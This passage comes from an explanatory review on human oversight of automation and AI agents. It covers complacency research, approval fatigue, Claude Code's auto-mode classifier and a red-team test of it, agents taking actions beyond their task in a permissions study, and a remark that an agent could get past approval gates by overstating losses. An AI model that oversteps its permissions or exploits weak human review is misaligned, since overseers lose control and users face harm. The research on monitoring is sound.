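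Kaber and colleagues then tested whether it matters which function is automated. Using 47 students, seven of them in a pilot study, they adaptively automated each of the four functions separately in a simulated control task. People adapted better to changes in the automation of information acquisition and action implementation than to changes in the automation of analysis and decision-making. The results also supported adaptive automation over fully manual control. This suggests that a security agent may disrupt analysts less if it starts gathering more evidence during an attack than if it starts choosing the response. However, students in a simulation are a weak basis for predicting how security analysts would react.

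Changing the level of autonomy frequently can cancel out the benefits. Inagaki cites an experiment in which control of a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and switching too often disrupted performance. A company could avoid this by keeping each new level in place for a minimum time.

The person also has to know which level applies. If the agent moves from an approval gate to a veto window during an attack, it starts treating the analyst's silence as consent instead of refusal. An analyst who missed the change might leave a request unanswered to keep a server online, and the agent would take it offline. A clear notice of the new default, with a countdown, would reduce this risk.

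People may not accept a system that takes authority from them. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied this by having people rate their trust in automation that could make decisions when time was short. Researchers are still developing such systems for air traffic control, including a digital assistant that Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues described in 2026.

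### Air defence

Air defence combines high risk with high urgency. Firing at the wrong aircraft could kill hundreds of people, and nobody can reverse it. But an incoming missile may hit a ship before the operator can complete the steps needed to fire.

Inagaki uses the Aegis combat system for warships, which has several modes, as an example of adaptive automation. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, which corresponds to level 5, the system prepares the weapon but a person must press the fire button. In fully automatic mode, which is level 7 or above, the system defends the ship without the operator intervening.

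The main argument for automatic engagement is that an operator may not be able to press the fire button in time. A delay would be more likely if several missiles arrived together, because the operator would have to deal with each one. An operator with only a few seconds might also have to rely on the same display that misled the machine, so she would catch few mistakes.

The main argument against automatic firing is that rare but catastrophic mistakes are hard to predict. A system may perform well in tests but fail in crowded airspace or against new enemy tactics. It could also repeat its mistake before anyone turned it off. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, notes that a decision to fire can quickly become a political one, so the harm may extend well beyond the people on the aircraft.

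The review rule can show where these arguments conflict. Let m be the chance that the operator answers too late and L the loss if a real missile gets through. Delay matters only when the threat is real, so asking first pays if

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × m × L

Suppose hitting an innocent aircraft would be as bad as losing the ship, the operator catches half of the system's mistakes, and the cost of her time is negligible. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, asking her is worthwhile only if she answers too late in fewer than about one case in 200. If it is wrong 20% of the time, asking is worthwhile even if she answers too late in up to one case in eight.

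On these invented figures, automatic fire is better against fast missiles over open sea, where mistaken identity is unlikely and the operator has little time. Human approval is better near civilian air routes if there is time to check. A commander could therefore grant authority in advance for a particular area, period and type of target, and withdraw it when conditions change. But nobody can measure p reliably for a battle that hasn't happened. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill people will also reject the calculation, whatever the figures.

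Hancock tested a related arrangement with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots steered the aircraft, monitored lights and gauges, and dealt with ground targets. In the fully automatic condition, the computer found each target and released the weapon. In the partly automatic condition, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot released the weapon.

Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled the weapon themselves, although Hancock had expected full automation to improve performance on these other tasks. They may have been slower with full automation because they still had to watch the system, since Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

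He concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The evidence supports this where a pilot has time to decide, but it doesn't show whether the same holds when a missile is seconds from a ship. The targets were simple shapes that appeared about once a minute, and the comparison measured how well pilots did their other tasks, not how many wrong targets they avoided.

### Urgency in schemes for AI agents

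Feng and colleagues' five levels, ExxonMobil's permission ladder and the risk formula in *Recursive Governance* have no variable for urgency. The cost model by Darapaneni and colleagues includes the cost of review but not the cost of delay.

Time pressure matters most when an agent needs approval and nobody replies. Feng and colleagues' definition of L4 doesn't specify how long the agent should wait or what it should do next. One L4 agent could therefore leave an infected server connected while another isolates the same server after two minutes without a reply.

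ExxonMobil's A3 covers the server case indirectly, because isolation is reversible. The agent could cut off the server without approval, and an engineer could reconnect it later. An urgent, irreversible action is harder to assign to a level, because under A3 the agent would normally have to wait for approval, and A4 would also remove approval for actions that aren't urgent.

A company could add urgency to either scheme by recording three things for each kind of action: how quickly losses grow, how long a person usually takes to answer at different times of day, and what the agent does when time runs out. The company can get response times from its approval logs, including the occasional hour-long delay that a daily average might hide. The loss per minute is harder to estimate, and the agent shouldn't be the only judge of it, because it could then bypass any approval gate by overestimating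 the losses from waiting.

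## How people perform when automation fails

If an agent isolates infected servers, the analyst on duty gets little practice at it. When the agent breaks down during an attack, she has to take over on a network she hasn't been watching closely. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with simulated flying, air traffic and process-control tasks. They usually predict that the more a task is automated, the better people and machines perform together while the automation works, and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

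### Why recovery might get worse

Automation reduces operators' workload, so they spend more time on other tasks and look less often at the work the machine has taken over. They can then become complacent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) proposes that complacency builds up in a loop. Each correct result raises operators' trust, so they check less, and if skipping a check does no harm, as is usual with a reliable machine, they check even less the next time.

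An operator who watches a machine make every choice may lose situation awareness, partly because she looks less and partly because people remember things better when they have worked them out or chosen them themselves. She can see all the readings and still have a weak grasp of what is going on. Over time, she also loses manual skill.

To test the prediction across systems, researchers have to say which of two systems is more automated. They use the degree of automation, which combines the functions a machine performs with how much of each it does. A system ranks higher if it does more of the same function or adds a later one. The measure can't rank a system that does more of an early function against one that does more of a later function. For example, it can't rank RCAgent, the Alibaba system that investigates faults but changes nothing, against a simple script that restarts servers.

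### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction with a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with another researcher. It combined the results of 18 earlier experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. In all but four, the participants were students.

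The experiments used different measures, such as seconds to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did, treating any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

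Suppose an experiment has three aids, and people recover equally well after using the two simpler ones but worse after using the most automated one. Of the three pairs of aids, two show worse recovery with more automation and one is a tie, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.816. Tau would be the same whether recovery with the most automated aid were slightly worse or disastrous, because it measures only the order of the results, not the size of the differences.

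The table gives the average tau for each outcome. A positive value means the outcome rose with automation. "Return to manual" means doing the task by hand after the automation fails.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published one-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Main task, return to manual | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Secondary tasks, automation working | 8 | .291 | .042 |
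| Secondary tasks, return to manual | 3 | 0 | None |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The p value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero if automation had no effect. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would double the p values to about .06 for return to manual and .10 for situation awareness, so neither would pass the usual threshold of .05. The opposite result was a real possibility, since situation awareness rose with automation in two of the 11 experiments.

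The evidence on workload is weaker than it appears in the table. The published test statistic is −1.284 for 12 experiments, which gives a one-tailed p of about .11 instead of .056. The benefit for routine work is much better supported and would remain significant under either a one-tailed or a two-tailed test.

Each experiment counts equally in these averages, however many people took part. The average for return to manual comes from nine experiments, so one or two can change it a lot. Performance fell with more automation in five of the nine, stayed about the same in three and improved in one.

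### Where the drop occurs

The researchers also separately analysed six experiments comparing machines that analyse information with machines that select an action. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual. They concluded that the danger rises most when a machine starts selecting actions. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. For example, a server agent would gather evidence and diagnose faults, and an engineer would pick the repair.

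This advice rests on less evidence than one would infer from the −.90. The researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, and only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Both came from the same group in Berlin, one reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) and the other by Manzey and colleagues in 2012. The details of the 2012 experiment point to a different boundary.

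In one study, 56 engineering students learned to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits until one of nine faults occurred. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record carbon dioxide readings and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

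One group worked without help, and three groups each had a different aid. The diagnosis aid named the fault. The advice aid also listed the actions to take, as at level 4 on the ten-point scale. The repair aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed them, as at level 5. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, which showed whether using an aid had affected manual performance.

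While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for students without one. The repair aid helped most. Its users identified a fault in about 21 seconds, while users of the other aids took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the repair group saved time by accepting it sooner.

When the students went back to manual work, every group diagnosed faults at least as well as before. Students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid also kept oxygen within limits better than in the first block, but those who had used the repair aid did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and their significant result comes from comparing the repair group with the other two groups combined.

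In this experiment, the loss affected only the skill that the machine had taken over, and it appeared only when the machine began to carry out actions itself. Students whose advice aid chose the actions for them recovered just as well as students who had chosen for themselves.

Manzey and colleagues report that Endsley and Kaber also found problems with returning to manual work mainly when an aid had carried out actions. Endsley and Kaber's article, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also links automated choice among options with higher situation awareness, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp boundary where automation starts making that choice.

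An older experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) is consistent with either boundary. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, until it failed. After the failure, they took longer to make decisions, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. According to Manzey and colleagues, the slowdown was largest in the group whose system resembled the repair aid, which chose an action and carried it out if the person consented.

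### Following a wrong diagnosis

Near the end of the fourth block of the life-support experiment, the aids also gave one wrong diagnosis, which looked like all the others. Manzey and colleagues had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

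Less automated aids did not protect people. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students with the diagnosis aid, seven with the advice aid and five with the repair aid. These differences were not significant. With only 14 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the direction of the results does not suggest that less automation would have helped.

Eleven of the 18 students who made the mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down.

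Manzey and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 88 other students, all of whom used the repair aid. The researchers stopped the simulation when a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not recall the readings correctly, even though all five would have looked careful in a log of the screens they opened.

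Students who had seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session, were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Two of 44 did, compared with nine of 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure also lowered their trust, which slowly recovered, but they kept checking about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. Whether the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before the mistake had no significant effect. This gives little support to the idea that a longer run of success leads to more errors, although all the runs in the experiment were short.

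An aid can mislead people and still be worth having. In the first experiment, it raised the share of correct diagnoses by about nine percentage points when it was right, and lowered it by about 36 points when it was wrong. On those figures, people would do better with the aid if it was wrong less than about one time in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would not justify an aid whose rare errors could kill someone.

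Other experiments suggest that a higher level can make wrong advice more harmful. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots made worse decisions with either aid than with none, and the aid that recommended a response did more damage. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) also reports harm from wrong advice in an air traffic task. Compared with working by hand, people detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

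### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Most of this evidence comes from students who learned a task in a few hours. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation.

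Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. They did not find the expected reduction in workload or decline in performance after a failure.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation, discusses four experiments. In one, conducted in a simulator run by the French utility EDF, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or how well people performed when the automation failed. It is unclear how much this experiment shows about professionals, because the presentation describes the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

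In a 2009 exploratory study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of events. They narrowed these down to 17 probable cases, which plant experts examined. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred, even though the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant.

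Wickens and colleagues raise several objections to the 2020 experiment. The most serious is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working and was available to help the crew deal with the fault. In the server example, this is like testing whether an agent helps an engineer handle a broken disk. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the agent itself stops working or gives bad advice.

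They also doubt the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say how important various plant readings were at a given moment, but not what the readings were. An experienced operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended this measure in their presentation, noting that it responded to changes in the scenario and had worked well in an experiment on teamwork.

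Two of the objections concern what the experiment could detect. It had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real decline in performance, and it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Finally, Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which showed more trouble staying in control of events as automation increased.

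In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve still limits what the experiment can show. The experiment is useful evidence that automating procedures need not make crews worse at handling broken equipment, but it provides little evidence about how they would cope if the procedure system itself broke.

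### Whether levels can predict performance

The argument is partly about whether a designer can look up a level of automation and predict how people will perform. David Kaber, who had tested adaptive automation with students, had his own doubts. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's response to him, reports his concern that individual experiments produce inconsistent trends and that models based on information processing may not describe operators in complex systems. Kaber still wanted to keep the approach and develop more detailed models, because designers find levels handy and have no ready replacement.

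Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would help. Predictions for a new control room would need a lot of data on how people perform in similar conditions. They note that researchers had pointed out the lack of such data by 1985. They also think complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. They prefer to build prototypes and test them with the people who will use them, rather than derive a design from general levels.

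They also argue that the trade-off largely disappears outside student experiments. They took the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students and added one of their own. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the five, got worse in one and did not change in three. Situation awareness stayed the same in three, rose in one and was not measured in the other.

This is a fair challenge to applying the averages to professional work, but it isn't strong evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect professionals. Only one of the five experiments measured how well people performed the main task after returning to manual control. The ranking method also scores any non-significant difference as zero, so a small experiment can produce a zero even if automation has an effect.

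The degree of automation is also hard to measure in realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their presentation how they tried to rank six nuclear scenarios from 1998 by how automated they were. They counted how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual work. They could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. Without a way to tell which scenario is more automated, researchers can't use the trade-off to make predictions about them.

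In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied expert participants in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation. They report that their study confirms some of the earlier laboratory findings.

The dispute continued in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures based on airline accidents and argued that experiments had used too simple an idea of failure. One critic replied that flaws in their method and concepts left their case against the lumberjack effect unsupported. Another commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that automation has no effect from a lack of evidence either way. That would help with the nuclear results, where the main findings on workload and failure were not statistically significant.

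Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect holds in complex workplaces. A company choosing an agent's level of autonomy can therefore use the research to decide what to test, but not to predict how much performance will drop at each level.

### When an AI agent is the part that fails

People in the return-to-manual experiments knew the machine had stopped, as the analyst would if an outage at the model provider stopped the phishing agent. She would then have to find and remove suspicious messages herself, and the life-support results suggest she would have most trouble with the steps the agent used to carry out. If she has spent a year approving deletions without making one, her company could have her practise deleting messages as well as recognising them.

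It is hard to estimate how much skill an analyst would lose by relying on an agent. She may use it for years, while the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues used their aids for two hours. Manzey and colleagues warn that their experiment may therefore understate the loss. A person may also have no manual skill to return to. The students had learned to run the life-support system before they got an aid, but a manager who approves code she couldn't have written can't take over from a coding agent, even if she has followed its work closely.

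An agent may also keep running but make a mistake, such as classifying a payroll notice as phishing. This is closer to the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, where students with less automated aids were no safer. If the agent moved from level 5 to level 4, the analyst would delete the message herself, but she could still follow the agent's advice and delete the payroll notice.

Letting the analyst see the agent fail first has better support. The students caught 57% of wrong diagnoses in the first experiment. In the second, they caught 80% if they had never seen a failure and 95% if they had. If reviews cost $4 and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, review pays when a mistake would do at least $350 of harm at the 57% catch rate, about $250 at 80%, and about $210 at 95%. A company could get some of this benefit by including known mistakes in an analyst's training. But the life-support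 aid made only one kind of mistake, a wrong diagnosis from a short list, while a general agent can go wrong in ways that no training example resembles.

The students also had an advantage over an engineer who sees only the log lines an agent has selected. The readings they needed were on their own screens, came from a source other than the aid, and clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

Showing operators more of what the agent is doing may not be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displaying the automation's activity helped operators when it controlled individual plant components. They did not find the same benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does when it plans and carries out a repair.

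## How people supervise AI agents

In the older experiments, an operator watched one process and dealt with an occasional fault. A person supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small actions a day, most of them harmless, or may let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Researchers have started to compare these arrangements in experiments. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published data on which its users choose.

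### Asking always, sometimes or never

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people in the United States use an agent that wrote for them in a group chat. The chat was either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip, and AI characters played the colleagues or relatives. Each participant first supplied real personal information, including some they didn't want the others to know.

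With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. With full autonomy, it sent everything while the participant watched. With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent messages by itself unless a separate model detected sensitive information, in which case it asked first. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all the personal information, only what the participant was willing to share, or none. Fifty people tried each of the nine combinations.

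People with the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy (0.79 points lower on the rating scale) and more trust (0.49 points higher) than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they decided on fewer messages. Concern, trust and willingness to use the agent didn't differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy.

People can feel in control of an agent without noticing when it discloses private information. Among people whose agent had all their information, 62% of those who approved every message recognised that it had disclosed something they had marked as private, compared with 68% of those using risk-contingent autonomy and 58% of those using full autonomy. Zhang and colleagues treat the 68% as an improvement, but with 50 people in each group, the difference between 62% and 68% is three people and could easily be chance. The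 detector also missed about 16% of the disclosures, which a risk-contingent agent sends without asking.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

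On average, the agent completed 54% of tasks correctly by itself. The figure was 53% when people supervised only the actions, 47% when they edited only the plan, and 56% when they did both. These small differences hide larger ones that point in opposite directions:

- **Exchanging currency.** The plan wrongly put two transactions in one step, and the agent never succeeded unless people could edit the plan. With editing, 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded.
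- **Planning a trip.** The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 22% of attempts succeeded when people checked each action, compared with about 5% when they didn't.
- **Setting alarms.** The plan was already correct. Success fell from 95% with the agent alone to 75% when people edited only the plan.

Participants were poor at telling which plans needed their help. For the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of people in each group distrusted the plan. Editing didn't significantly improve this, and supervising either stage made the work more demanding. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. But people may still struggle to spot a plausible but wrong plan, since a better model's mistakes could be harder to see.

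### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. On the ten-point scale, this is a move from level 5 to about level 7, with the user still able to stop the agent.

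The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew much. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, after which the figure fell somewhat. The agent also limited itself by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it.

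Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

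A log records when a user clicked "approve" or interrupted the agent, but not whether she read the command, whether she was right to interrupt, or which errors she let through. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that people catch more mistakes. Users may also review the finished code later in another program, which the log doesn't cover.

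The comparison by experience has another problem, because people who go on to use the agent 750 times may have been more trusting, or had harder work, from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks and the product's default settings could explain some of the pattern. It also argues that legally requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Experienced users avoid such approvals, which supports the claim about friction, but the usage data don't measure how much harm the approvals prevented.

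### How approval becomes rubber-stamping

Even a careful person can start rubber-stamping proposals, or approving them without examining them, when there are too many to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Most of the requests are also harmless, so reading them carefully rarely changes the answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors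 they catch.

An approval prompt often gives the reviewer too little information to judge the action. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer database. The reviewer would have to investigate to find out, and she becomes less likely to do so as the number of waiting requests grows.

Giving a supervisor the agent's full record doesn't ensure that she will catch its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could follow every step and take over at any time, but ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

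The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants these are rough estimates, but the last one suggests that user satisfaction can be a misleading measure of a review screen.

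Finally, people scrutinise permission requests less as they approve more of them, much as they grew complacent with older automation. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring how they responded to it. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

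Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where approving a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. And Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. Even so, the overall catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 70% in the phishing example. At $4 a review and a 2% error rate, a reviewer with that catch rate is worth paying only if a mistake costs about $1,500 or more.

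### When agents write more than people can review

Code review has similar problems on a larger scale. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, and a colleague usually examines the change before merging it into the main version. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests and the tool use of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

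The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
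| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers were probably scrutinizing changes less, since the number that deserved a comment is unlikely to have stayed at three while the workload doubled. Still, a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

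However, among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers seem to have examined some of the AI's work closely while letting more changes through without comment overall.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate can't show that the lost reviews were of little use, because reviewers control it. If they become more lenient, they merge bad changes along with good ones and the rate holds steady.

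Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the merge. A sudden large increase in broken code would probably have raised the revert rate, so He and colleagues rightly treat the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can stay in place for years.

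Suppose developers normally revert 20 of every 1,000 changes, and careful review used to stop another ten with serious defects. If only one of those ten would have led to a revert within the study period, dropping the reviews would raise the number of reverts from 20 to 21. Nobody could detect that difference in the company's data, even though all ten defective changes would have reached customers.

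Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, so the share reverted fell even though developers undid more changes. The researchers also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change. They found no significant increase, but they couldn't tell which files a fix touched. Quality may have held up because the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. The flat rates are as consistent with that as with hidden defects.

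*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code.

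The review rate was much lower for people who run fleets of agents. It was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, then fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, which could mean closer attention or worse code.

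### Asking fewer questions

If people stop reading requests because there are too many, an agent could ask only about the actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software and who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

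One group had to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
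| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who still approved 46% of them. Removing eight harmless prompts saved time but didn't make people stricter about the other ten.

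The rules did worse because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved 67% of the requests. Part of that rate comes from selection, since someone who would have refused to let the agent read her messages could choose "never" and not see the prompt. But this group also blocked less overall, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment, than the group asked to approve every action. It also blocked less than the model's group, but that difference wasn't reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

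This evidence is not strong enough to reject selective approval. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Some of the overreach was arguably welcome, since 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Above all, the study took about eleven minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts would keep people alert through a working day.

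Anthropic has gone further by letting a model make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, so its earlier usage data shows how people approved actions before the product changed.

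The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have caught 0.6% more. This comparison heavily favours the classifier, but the published results don't include how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test. In a separate exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

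Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read a rare, serious approval request more carefully than the testers read theirs, and the experiment didn't examine whether they do.

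### Plans, rechecks and rotation

Reviewing one plan takes less time than approving thirty steps, and the 39% rejection rate suggests people engage with plans. But in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, most people trusted flawed plans, and editing lowered the quality of every plan that was already perfect. Plan review also can't catch a mistake that arises later, like the badly chosen itinerary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested three summaries of finished work. People caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often defended wrong answers by saying the process looked reasonable. A summary organised around the task's requirements worked best.

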